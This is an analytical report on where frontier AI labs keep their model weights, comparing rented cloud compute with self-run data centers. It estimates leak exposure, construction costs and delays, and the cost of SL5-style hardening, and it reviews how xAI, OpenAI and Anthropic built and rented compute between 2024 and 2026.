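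| Server administrators | C, I, A | Cloud company | Lab | Lab | Lab | Parent |
| Rack technicians | C, I, A | Cloud company | Lab | Lab | Lab | Parent |
| Guards | C, I, A | Cloud company | Colocation company | Lab | Lab | Parent |
| Power and cooling engineers | A; also C and I if they can reach the racks | Cloud company | Colocation company | Lab | Lab | Parent |
| Landlord's managers | C, I, A | None | Colocation company | Developer | None | None |
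| Outsiders sharing the site | C, I, A | Other customers | Other tenants | None | None | Cloud customers |
| Designers and builders | C, I, A | Cloud company's | Colocation company's | Developer's | Lab's | Parent's |
| Accelerator maker | C, I, A | Outside company | Outside company | Outside company | Outside company | Parent and a design partner |
| Server and firmware makers | C, I, A | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Parent and component makers |
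| Fibre carriers | A | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Mostly parent |
| Electric and water utilities | A | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies |
| **Organisations or groups that could copy the weights** | | **6** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

The count in the bottom row treats all the builders as one group, and all the server and firmware makers as another.

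If Lab H moves from the public cloud to its own campus, the cloud company and its other customers drop off the list. The administrator, technician, guard and engineer jobs move to a new employer, though some of the same people may fill them. Lab H's researchers, the accelerator maker, the server and firmware makers, the carriers and the utilities stay on the list. New builders replace the cloud company's. The number of organisations or groups that could copy the weights therefore falls from six to four. If Lab H hired a contractor to run the campus, the number would rise to five, the same as under a lab-run lease.

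Colocation and the public cloud both score six, but their risks are far from equal. A cloud administrator can log in to a server, whereas a colocation guard would have to open a locked rack and know how to tamper with the server inside.

### Weigh the parties

To compare the arrangements properly, we need the chance that each party leaks the weights. Lab H would depend on some of these parties anywhere, while the others come with the site. Let *s* be the chance that a shared supplier or the lab itself leaks the weights in a given year. Let *o* be the same chance for the operator of rented compute, including its staff and builders, and *r* for the lab's own facility team and builders.

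If these leaks are independent, the exposure, meaning the chance of at least one in the year, is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*) when rented, and 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) when self-run.

All the percentages below are illustrative.

| *s* | *o* | *r* | Exposure when rented | Exposure when self-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 7.85% | 5.95% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 7.85% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 3% | 1% | 22.4% | 20.8% |

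Subtracting one formula from the other gives a reduction of (1 − *s*)(*o* − *r*). Ownership therefore helps only if *r* is lower than *o*, whatever the value of *s*. But when *s* is higher, ownership removes a smaller share of the exposure. A good facility team removes about a quarter of it when *s* is 5%, but only about a fourteenth when *s* is 20%.

In the first example, Lab H's exposure would still be 5% even if the facility team never failed. Lab H could get the same benefit as moving by staying on rented compute and lowering *s* from 5% to about 3%, perhaps by vetting its researchers better and removing weights from laptops.

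We can't safely assume that *s* is close to zero. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that company insiders could gain unauthorised access to its models, that someone could apply for a job under a false identity, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so these warnings don't show how large *s* is. The same threats would apply to a lab's facility team, so *r* isn't zero either.

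### Copies held by several operators

A lab may keep the same weights with several operators, and a thief needs only one copy. If *k* operators each have a chance *o* of leaking the weights, the exposure is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*)^*k*.

An additional site of the lab's own multiplies the chance of staying safe by (1 − *r*). With *s* at 5%, *o* at 3% for each operator and *r* at 1%, the results are:

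| Where the weights are | Exposure |
| --- | --- |
| One operator | 7.85% |
| Three operators | 13.3% |
| Three operators and the lab's own site | 14.2% |
| Two operators and the lab's own site | 11.5% |
| The lab's own site only | 5.95% |

A lab that opens a very secure campus but keeps all its cloud copies of the weights is slightly worse off than before. It gains only when it deletes copies elsewhere, including backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can defeat an otherwise well-protected system. If Lab H moved everything to its campus but left a backup with a former operator, that operator would still belong in the formula.

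Three operators is a realistic number. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft describes the version on its Foundry platform as "hosted on Azure", its own cloud. For a while Anthropic could claim that Claude was the only frontier model on all three clouds, as quoted in mpt.solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now*.

OpenAI has since caught up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft* reported that a new agreement with Microsoft in April 2026 let OpenAI serve customers of any cloud provider. OpenAI now describes its models as "served directly from Amazon Bedrock", Amazon's service for running AI models. On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its frontier models were coming to Google Cloud too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*, Google began by giving selected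 business customers a private preview that included OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A model's appearance in a cloud company's catalogue doesn't prove that the weights are on that company's servers. Anthropic, for example, sells a version of its platform that customers pay for through Amazon but which processes their data outside Amazon's network. The phrases "hosted on Azure" and "served directly from Amazon Bedrock" are stronger evidence, though neither company has published a list of where its weights are.

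Anthropic may have more than three operators to consider. Besides its three main cloud suppliers, it has agreed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It also rents Nvidia chips from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If all six companies received a copy and each had a 3% chance of leaking it, the exposure would be 20.9%. Some of this capacity isn't ready yet, and some may never hold the most valuable models.

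The risk also grows with the number of buildings that hold a copy of the weights. Nscale is negotiating to provide Anthropic with a second building at its West Virginia campus, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). Suppose an operator's 3% consists of a 1% chance that its central administrators or executives leak the weights and a 2% chance that the staff of each building do. A copy in a second building would raise the operator's total to about 4.9%. The same applies to a lab that runs several campuses of its own.

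### Why the old copies tend to stay

A lab would get the full reduction only by leaving its operators altogether, which few labs are likely to do soon. Customers who already buy everything through Amazon or Google want to buy AI models there too, and a lab that withdrew its models could lose those customers to a competitor. Long contracts also discourage a lab from leaving. The Wall Street Journal report says Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic could leave those machines idle, but it has told investors that its customers want more computing than it has.

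Microsoft may remain a party OpenAI has to trust even if OpenAI stops using Microsoft's servers. *AWS Cracks Microsoft's OpenAI Monopoly* reports that Microsoft will continue to license OpenAI's products through 2032. The licence might not include a copy of the weights, but if it does, OpenAI could run every server it uses and still depend on Microsoft to guard that copy.

A lab could instead sort its models by how much damage their theft would cause. It could keep an unreleased model only at its own site, and send the cloud companies only the models it sells through them. The unreleased model would then have an exposure of 5.95%, while a model on three clouds would have 13.3%, or 14.2% if the lab also ran it at its own site.

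This could cover a large share of a lab's computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A lab that moves work to whichever machines are free would have to give up some of that flexibility to keep a model in one place.

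Anthropic's own expansion may add operators. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it plans to install chips it controls in data centers built to its specifications, according to Newmoney's *Anthropic*, which relays a Financial Times report. But Forlini writes that outside partners will manage the data centers. Even if Anthropic can keep those partners away from the racks, their guards and engineers would still belong in the count.

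### Test the assumptions

The formula treats the operators' failures as independent, although the operators may share contractors or software. If all three always failed together, three copies would be no more dangerous than one, and the exposure would be 7.85% instead of 13.3%. The true figure is probably between the two, so the formula likely overstates the harm from extra copies. A flaw that would affect Lab H's own campus as well as the operators belongs in *s*, which moving wouldn't reduce.

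The probabilities are guesses and would be hard to replace with measurements. RAND found at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Two cases are far too few to estimate *s*, let alone to compare operators. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of site leaks weights less than once a century would take about 300 site-years without a leak. Even then, some thefts might have gone unnoticed, because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

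Expert judgement is the main alternative. RAND asked its experts how feasible each attack route was for different kinds of attackers and published rounded averages of their answers, though most of them commented on only a minority of the routes. A lab could run a similar exercise for *o* and *r*, but its security staff might be too generous to the team they would be managing. Asking people outside the lab and using a range of values would be safer. If *o* is between 2% and 4% and *r* is between 1% and 5%, for instance, Lab H can't tell whether moving would help.

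The formula also doesn't account for how an intelligent adversary chooses a target. Suppose that Lab H has copies with three operators whose chances of a leak are 1%, 3% and 10%, and that *s* is still 5%. If thieves try all three, the exposure is 17.9%. If they can attack only one operator and choose the weakest, it is 14.5%. Adding a campus with a 1% chance of a leak wouldn't change the 14.5%, since those thieves would still choose the weakest operator. If Lab H instead removed its weights from the weakest operator, which wouldn't require a new building, the exposure would fall to 8.8% against thieves who try everyone and to 7.85% against those who choose one target.

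An adversary who loses access to an operator may also turn to the lab's researchers or suppliers, which would raise *s*. The move could also raise *s* directly, because orders in the lab's own name make its shipments easier to intercept. In the first example, ownership reduced the exposure from 7.85% to 5.95%. If the move raised *s* from 5% to 6.9%, that gain would disappear.

### Is a specialist safer than a lab's first facility?

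Whether *r* is lower than *o* depends largely on whether experience matters more than motivation. A large cloud company has run data centers for years and can apply what it learns at one site to all the others, and many of its customers ask for evidence of its security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's service terms guarantee that its Nitro System keeps Amazon's own operators out. Customers can therefore hold Amazon to that guarantee, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that outsiders can find such restrictions difficult to verify. Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors, so this isn't an entirely independent endorsement.

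A lab would have to build up comparable skill while growing quickly. Anthropic (2025) expected the data centers it announced with Fluidstack in Texas and New York to create about 800 permanent jobs. Thezvi puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If Anthropic employed all 800 people itself, its workforce would grow by about 15%, mostly in jobs it doesn't usually fill. Its managers might never have hired a guard or a cooling engineer before.

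The argument for the lab is that it has more to lose if the weights leak. An operator that leaks them may lose a customer and part of its reputation, while the lab loses control of its main product. A lab that runs its own site can also turn away visitors, leave out remote-support features and refuse to run outsiders' programs, even when this makes the site less convenient. A cloud company has to satisfy many customers and may have its own AI models to consider. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might "gain insight" into its business. Anthropic is referring to commercial information in the second warning and doesn't accuse them of taking weights.

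But a lab with a strong motive to protect its weights also has a strong motive to keep its machines running. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Such a lab will be tempted to delay patches and rush its vetting. An operator under contract faces similar pressure, but the lab's security staff can at least challenge it from outside, whereas at a self-run site they would have to challenge their own chief executive.

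An experienced operator is probably less likely to leak the weights at first, at least if the main threat is an outside spy. A lab's first facility could become safer later, because most beginners' mistakes can be fixed and the lab will still be more motivated to protect the weights. If the lab mainly fears that the operator will steal the weights, its own facility is safer from the start.

Suppose that Lab H's facility team has a 6% chance of leaking the weights in its first year, 3% in its second and 1% in each of the next three, while a specialist operator stays at 3% throughout. With *s* at 5% a year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 33.6% with the operator and 31.5% at Lab H's own site, although Lab H's site is riskier in the first year. Lab H could reduce the risk further by leaving its best weights with the operator for that year while its new staff practised on older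 models. The five-year chance of a leak of those weights would then be 29.4%, provided that the practice made the team as competent as a year with the real weights would have, and that the operator deleted its copy when Lab H moved them.

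## Price the delay and the capital

The five-year comparison assumed that Lab H's campus already existed. Lab H would first have to pay for the campus and wait for it to be built. Until it opened, the weights would stay with the operators Lab H wanted to leave.

### What a gigawatt costs

The largest AI campuses draw about a gigawatt, so analysts usually quote costs per gigawatt. These figures depend on which equipment's power is counted and which chips are assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt drawn by the servers, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole facility, including cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60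 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips.

Bernstein puts the cost of one rack of Nvidia GB200 accelerators at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the infrastructure around it. Applying these shares to $35 billion gives a rough breakdown:

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | If the lab leases the building | If the lab rents the servers |
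| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers and networking | About $20 billion | Lab pays up front | Lab pays through rent |
| Power and cooling equipment | About $12 billion | Mostly through rent | Lab pays through rent |
| Shell, land and the rest | About $3 billion | Mostly through rent | Lab pays through rent |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts land at only about 1% of the capital cost. By Bernstein's figures, cooling equipment accounts for about 4%, transformers 5%, and generators and turbines 6%.

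IT hardware is about 58% of the cost of a campus in Bernstein's estimate, 68% in Epoch's, and 80% in a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors cite. A lab that owns its servers in somebody else's building has therefore already paid for the larger part of a campus. It also administers those servers, so the remaining money mostly buys control of the building, its entrances and its power.

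### What a tenant pays instead

A lab that leases the building avoids the capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $14 billion, but its rent has to give the landlord a return on that money. Epoch AI annualizes a facility's capital cost by multiplying it by 0.13, which covers depreciation and the cost of capital. At that rate, the lab would pay about $1.8 billion a year, or $27 billion over a 15-year lease, before the landlord's profit.

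Renting the servers too can cost far more than owning them. Epoch estimates that a hyperscaler pays $8.5 million a year per megawatt to own and run a site with a gigawatt of servers. Lab H's 100,000 accelerators would draw about 200 megawatts, so at that rate they would cost $1.7 billion a year to own and run, or just under $2 per accelerator-hour. In May 2026, the lowest on-demand price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for a GB200 accelerator was $10.50 an hour. At a rounded price of $10 an hour, Lab H would pay $8.8 billion a year.

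A customer who signs for several years usually pays less than the on-demand price. At $4 an hour, the four-year bill would be $14 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for owning. But large customers don't always get a discount when chips are scarce. Google's agreement with SpaceX works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, though Google can also cancel at short notice.

Lab H's costs would probably be higher than a hyperscaler's, because lenders charge a young company more. If the IT equipment lasted only three years, Epoch's $8.5 million would rise to about $13 million, and Lab H's bill would rise to $2.6 billion a year.

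Rogers, writing for ordinary enterprises, warned that dedicated clusters cost more than the cloud unless their owners use them heavily. Frontier labs generally use theirs heavily. If owning costs $2 an hour and renting costs $10, owning is cheaper once the machines are busy more than a fifth of the time. If renting costs $4, the threshold rises to half. The harder problem for a lab is raising the capital at the start and surviving if demand for its models falls after it has spent the money.

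### The 122-day cluster and the usual wait

xAI says it built Colossus, its first cluster in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. According to the company's website, as quoted in Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), others had said it would take 24 months, so xAI "questioned everything, removed whatever was unnecessary". By March 2025 the cluster had 200,000 chips, hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records.

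xAI saved much of the build time by using a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new shell. It also brought in mobile gas generators, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it ran turbines before it had formal air permits. They regard this as too unusual to guide estimates for other sites. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days just to fit out a building after the roof is finished, which is longer than xAI's entire project.

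A lab that wants a hardened site would have trouble copying this. An old factory has no radio shielding in its walls, and four months leaves little time to vet builders or inspect servers.

Most projects take much longer. The table compares published times, which start and finish at different points.

| Route | Time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserving about 1,000 accelerators in a cloud | Hours to days | Reservation to first use |
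| Buying tens of thousands of GPUs | About 6 months | Order to delivery |
| Colossus | 122 days | xAI's figure for the build |
| First phase of Stargate Abilene, 147 megawatts | 13 months | Start of project to power |
| Typical US site with its own power | 18 months | Approval to first operation |
| Typical US site on the grid | 30 months | Approval to first operation |
| Gigawatt campuses that Epoch tracks | 1 to 3.6 years | Start of construction to one gigawatt |

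The 18- and 30-month estimates come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who chose cautious figures. They examined projects that averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 on the grid, but they expect longer queues in future. Their estimates exclude the search for a site and the early permits, and they allow another year to bring a 100-megawatt data center up to full capacity. Epoch's one-year minimum is xAI's projection for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2.

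Most of the delay comes from getting electricity to the site. Connecting a new data center to the grid typically takes one to three years in the United States, and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, compared with about one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers make them to order, so a lab can't easily buy one before it has designed the site.

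Gas turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection, but buyers have to wait for the turbines too. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner.

Renting is nearly instant only for small clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that Google Cloud accepts reservations on six hours' to three days' notice, but for at most 1,024 TPUs. Nobody is likely to have 100,000 spare accelerators for Lab H. If a cloud company has to build the cluster, its customer waits for the same electrical transformers an owner would. Renting saves time at this scale when the operator started building long before the customer asked for the cluster.

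Renting compute from an operator can be slower than buying machines. xAI tried to arrange capacity for its Grok 3 model with Oracle's cloud, but eventually acquired the machines itself because that was faster.

### What six months costs

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If a lab's campus opens *t* years late and the frontier grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lab falls behind by a factor of *gᵗ*. At fivefold growth, a six-month delay means the lab trains with about 2.2 times (√5) less computing than it could have had.

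More recent figures give a somewhat smaller penalty. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the record for computing capacity at a single site had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's total computing to grow roughly fourfold over the current year, based partly on other forecasters' figures.

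| Delay | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.5 times less | 1.4 times less | 1.3 times less |
| 6 months | 2.2 times less | 2.0 times less | 1.8 times less |
| 12 months | 5.0 times less | 4.0 times less | 3.3 times less |
| 18 months | 11.2 times less | 8.0 times less | 5.9 times less |

The fivefold rate may not last. According to Epoch's article on lead times, labs can sustain it for a year or two by giving training a larger share of their machines, but that share can't grow forever. The table also assumes that all of the lab's growth depends on the new campus. If Lab H gets 80% of its planned computing from rented machines, a late campus would still leave it with that 80%, which is 1.25 times less than planned rather than 2.2 times less.

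Delay also costs money directly. For a 100-megawatt US data center worth about $10 billion over its life, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a loss of $353 million from a six-month delay and about $550 million from a one-year delay. The losses are this large mainly because a new site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month, and money that arrives later is worth less. They expect similar economics at a gigawatt, where a six-month delay would cost about $3.5 billion.

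These amounts assume that the owner could sell computing at about $10 an hour, and the authors stress that their revenue estimates are uncertain. They also don't estimate the cost of falling behind competitors. A frontier lab may care more about falling behind than about the lost rent, since with a weaker model it would have fewer customers and its researchers would have worse tools for building the next one.

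### What the security adds

Epoch AI's annual cost model includes water and external cables but has no separate entry for security. A lab can still make a rough estimate by assuming that hardening a one-gigawatt campus adds 10% to the $14 billion for the building and its equipment, and that the site needs 300 more vetted people, at $250,000 a year each, to serve as escorts and as the second person on two-person jobs. These figures are guesses, and a contractor's quote for the shielding would be more useful than any of them.

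Repairs would also take longer. If 5% of accelerators fail each year and each failure stops an eight-accelerator server, a one-day repair leaves about 0.1% of servers idle on average. If escorts and inspections stretch every repair to two weeks, the idle share rises to 1.5%. Keeping inspected spares on site would cut the wait, though the lab would have to buy them in advance.

| Item | Illustrative annual cost |
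| --- | --- |
| Hardened construction ($1.4 billion up front) | $180 million |
| Extra vetted staff | $75 million |
| Machines idle during slower repairs | $120 million |
| Confidential computing, at a 2% loss of speed | $170 million |
| **Total** | **About $550 million** |

The total is about 6% of what the campus would cost to own and run anyway. But if the shielding work delayed the opening by six months, the lab would lose about $3.5 billion, more than six years of these costs. A lab deciding how much security it can afford should therefore worry most about the construction schedule.

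The table leaves out what may be the largest cost. Thiergart and colleagues keep the SL5 Network offline, so its machines can't serve customers when researchers don't need them. Each 10% of the year that the whole campus sat idle would waste about $850 million. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research, and they expect it to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access. Such a lab might easily keep the machines busy, but a lab that relies on sales would struggle to.

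### Why the SL5 Task Force wants labs to start early

The SL5 draft sets targets of readiness by 2028 or 2029 and a switch within six months, which allow for a lab suddenly discovering that its models need this protection, for example when they begin to automate AI research. By then it would be too late to start anything that takes years, so shielded buildings, accelerators with the right security features and an experienced vetting team have to exist, or be nearly ready, before the lab decides to switch.

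Suppose a lab wants a site to begin operating at the start of 2029. If the site relies on a grid connection, the lab needed its approvals 30 months earlier, by July 2026. With on-site power, it has until July 2027. To reach full capacity by 2029, it would have to start about a year earlier in each case. These dates assume an ordinary data center, and shielding or slower vetting of builders could require an even earlier start.

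The case for waiting is that the lab may never need SL5, or may build to the wrong specification. The SL5 draft is preliminary, and its requirements for the building could change. The forecasts of automated research behind the 2028–2029 target could also be wrong.

Suppose hardening costs $1.4 billion during construction and twice as much afterwards, and the later work leaves the halls empty for six months. At Epoch's annual cost for a gigawatt, the idle campus would waste another $4.25 billion, bringing the cost of hardening later to about $7 billion. Early hardening then pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 20%. If the early work has only an even chance of meeting the final standard, and the lab would have to pay the full later cost if it didn't, the threshold rises to 40%.

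I think this favours hardening early for a lab that takes the 2028 forecasts seriously, at least where the requirements are unlikely to change. Thiergart and colleagues say the site and building layout should allow for several layers of barriers around the protected areas. A lab can leave room for fences and a guarded approach at little cost, whatever the final standard requires of the walls.

### One hardened site and rented machines for the rest

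Few labs could harden all their computing, but the draft applies SL5 only to "covered models" and related secrets. Covered models are those that the lab decides are capable enough to need SL5. A lab could keep these models and secrets at one site that it owns, or leases and runs itself, and use rented machines for everything else. The rented machines would have to stay off the SL5 Network, because every facility on that network must meet the SL5 requirements.

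At Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt, a 200-megawatt site would cost $8.8 billion. On the earlier assumption, hardening it would add $280 million, compared with $1.4 billion for a gigawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that on-site power works well for hundreds of megawatts but is difficult for gigawatts, so a smaller site could open sooner. It would also need fewer builders to vet. The lab could continue its less sensitive work on rented machines, so a late opening would delay only part of its research.

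The draft limits researchers' flexibility by banning interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. After changing a line of code, a researcher couldn't run it on a covered model until someone had tested and signed the new version. Experiments that AI models write could run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in confined machines without direct access to the weights.

Outside data would have to wait in a physically separate staging area while software screened it for hidden attacks and people reviewed whatever the software flagged. A team used to downloading a new dataset and training on it the same afternoon would find this very slow.

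The lab also couldn't move work freely between its hardened site and its rented machines. If sensitive work kept the 200-megawatt hardened site busy only 70% of the time, the idle hours would waste about $510 million a year. The lab could run ordinary jobs in those hours, but its staff would then have to follow the site's strict rules for work that didn't need them. And when the site was full, sensitive jobs would have to wait even if rented machines were idle.

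Lab H would have to decide which models are sensitive before it trains them. If it trained a model on rented machines and only later discovered how capable it was, moving the weights to the hardened site wouldn't undo any earlier theft. It would be more cautious to train every model that might cross the threshold inside the hardened site from the start, but the site would then fill up faster.

A self-owned data center may also be too small by the time it opens. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at one site had been doubling every ten months. If that continued, the record would grow about 3.5-fold during an 18-month build, and a site planned to match today's record would open with less than a third of the new one's capacity. The lab could still install the newest chips, since it buys those last, but it couldn't quickly get more electricity.

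A second hardened site would only partly solve the problem, because the draft's limits on moving weights between sites may rule out training one model across both. The lab would do better to leave space for more halls on the first site. Land is cheap enough, but the lab would need to join the queue for the extra power years before knowing whether it would use that power.

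## Read the labs' building choices of 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, the three large independent labs, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, all moved some of their work into data centers built or converted for them. A lab might do this to protect its weights or to get more computing power, and in a press release it can give whichever reason suits the audience. The deals are better evidence than the press releases because they show which companies each lab was willing to depend on.

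### What each motive would look like

A lab that chose its buildings for security would keep its most sensitive weights at sites it runs itself. It would reduce the number of companies hosting copies, and accept delays while it vetted builders and inspected machines. A lab that mainly wanted capacity would choose the sites where electricity was available soonest. It would keep adding hosting companies, and might rent from a competitor with spare chips.

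Leasing or buying a building fits both motives, so it is weak evidence for either. The table shows how much three kinds of behaviour should change the view of someone who starts out thinking the two motives are equally likely. The percentages are guesses.

| What the lab does | Chance if security-led | Chance if capacity-led | Resulting odds, security to capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leases a building and runs it | 60% | 50% | 1.2 to 1 |
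| Keeps its most sensitive weights in a few restricted clusters | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Rents servers from a competing lab | 5% | 40% | 1 to 8 |

A lab can have both motives, of course, and may apply them to different decisions.

### xAI owns its buildings and rents them out

Elon Musk's xAI comes closest to owning and running its own site. It trained Grok 2 on machines rented from Oracle, then built Colossus itself in 122 days for the next model. Musk said in July 2024 that xAI needed to control the project directly because its competitiveness depended on being faster than any other AI company.

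Dell and Supermicro assembled the first racks. xAI administered its own servers, so it became responsible for patching them, including Supermicro's BMC firmware. In March 2025, the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI had bought a second Memphis building, of about a million square feet, which became Colossus 2. In December, Musk said the company had bought a third building nearby.

xAI doesn't own all the chips inside. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that it had led the financing for a fund to buy $5.4 billion of data-center equipment, including Nvidia GB200 accelerators, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. Like the finance company in the Lab H example, the fund matters mainly if xAI stops paying.

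Owning the buildings didn't keep xAI's weights in one place either. Microsoft and Oracle began offering Grok 3 on their clouds in 2025, and Microsoft hosted the model itself. A thief could therefore have tried to get Grok 3's weights through Microsoft's staff instead of getting past the guards in Memphis. xAI has also published the weights of some older models, so theft matters mainly for its newer ones.

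Since the merger with SpaceX in February 2026, the company has rented out computing capacity on a large scale. Besides its agreement with Google, it has several with Anthropic, signed or amended between May and October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, quoting Anthropic's prospectus, that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. With Google's $920 million, SpaceX would collect about $4 billion a month from two competitors.

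A self-owned campus normally excludes other tenants, but if SpaceX's customers share a site with Grok, they raise the number of parties in the worked example from four to five. How much this matters depends on how well SpaceX separates its customers' machines and management networks from its own, which the reported terms don't show.

xAI has said much less in public about protecting its weights than about how fast it builds. Two known incidents involved its staff and would have been possible in any building. In May 2025 Krebs on Security reported that an employee had left a key on a public website for about two months, giving anyone who found it access to dozens of private models. The key allowed people to use the models, which is different from copying their weights. That August, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information before leaving for OpenAI.

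### OpenAI went from one cloud to many

At the start of 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That June, the two companies and Oracle announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's data centers, as an extension of Microsoft's cloud. The exclusivity ended in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025.

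OpenAI then signed with several suppliers. Its contracts with CoreWeave reached $22.4 billion by September 2025, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* lists four more alliances from 2025: at least 10 gigawatts with Nvidia, 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators with Broadcom, up to 6 gigawatts with AMD and 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle. These totals overlap because AMD's accelerators, for example, still need a data center and an operator. The Decoder also noted that the plans might never materialise.

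OpenAI's best-known data center project is Stargate, which it announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The four partners planned to invest $500 billion over four years. According to the announcement, SoftBank had financial responsibility and OpenAI had operational responsibility, which makes it sound as though OpenAI would run the data centers.

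OpenAI doesn't run most of what matters for security at Abilene, the first site. Crusoe developed the campus and owns it with investment partners. Oracle leases the capacity, supplies the servers and rents the computing to OpenAI. Oracle's job advertisements suggest that its employees handle the machines and at least some of the physical security. OpenAI's "operational responsibility" therefore seems to have meant responsibility for the overall programme. By the definitions used here, Abilene is operator-run compute on a campus built largely for one customer.

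OpenAI has also planned sites where it would be more involved with the building. In January 2026 it announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would build and operate a 1.2-gigawatt data center for it in Milam County, Texas, partly to OpenAI's design. OpenAI could ask for thicker walls and better doors, but SB Energy's staff would still look after them. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement who would administer the servers.

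OpenAI said it did all this to get more computing capacity. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company could have grown even faster with more computing, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI described infrastructure as its main competitive advantage.

OpenAI has worked on security separately from its building deals. In May 2024 it called for accelerators that could prove their identity before receiving the key to encrypted weights, an approach similar to one Pattern Labs and Anthropic later described. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had isolated some of its technology on offline systems, blocked outside connections unless staff approved them, and tightened physical security at its data centers. These steps suggest that OpenAI took theft seriously, but they don't explain why it added Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google as hosts.

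### Anthropic's many hosts

Anthropic started 2024 with two large cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, which were also its investors. Amazon built the most visible site, a 2.2-gigawatt complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, to help train Anthropic's models, according to Euro2day's *Η Anthropic επενδύει $50 δισ. σε νέα κέντρα δεδομένων στις ΗΠΑ*. Microsoft joined them in November 2025.

That same month, Anthropic announced the $50 billion plan for data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. The sites would be "custom built for Anthropic with a focus on maximizing efficiency for our workloads". Anthropic chose Fluidstack for capacity reasons, citing its "exceptional agility" and ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly.

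By February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic had recruited Tim Hughes from Stack Infrastructure and Brett Rogers, who had spent six years building data centers at Google. Winnie Leung, who had more than 20 years' experience at Google, was already on the team. Executives were discussing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over several years. A lab would need such people both to negotiate leases and to run sites, so the hires don't show which Anthropic intended to do.

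In June, CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* cited a report by The Information that Anthropic planned to "lease and manage" its own data centers. The company had reportedly signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for sites totaling more than a gigawatt of capacity. Anthropic didn't immediately comment.

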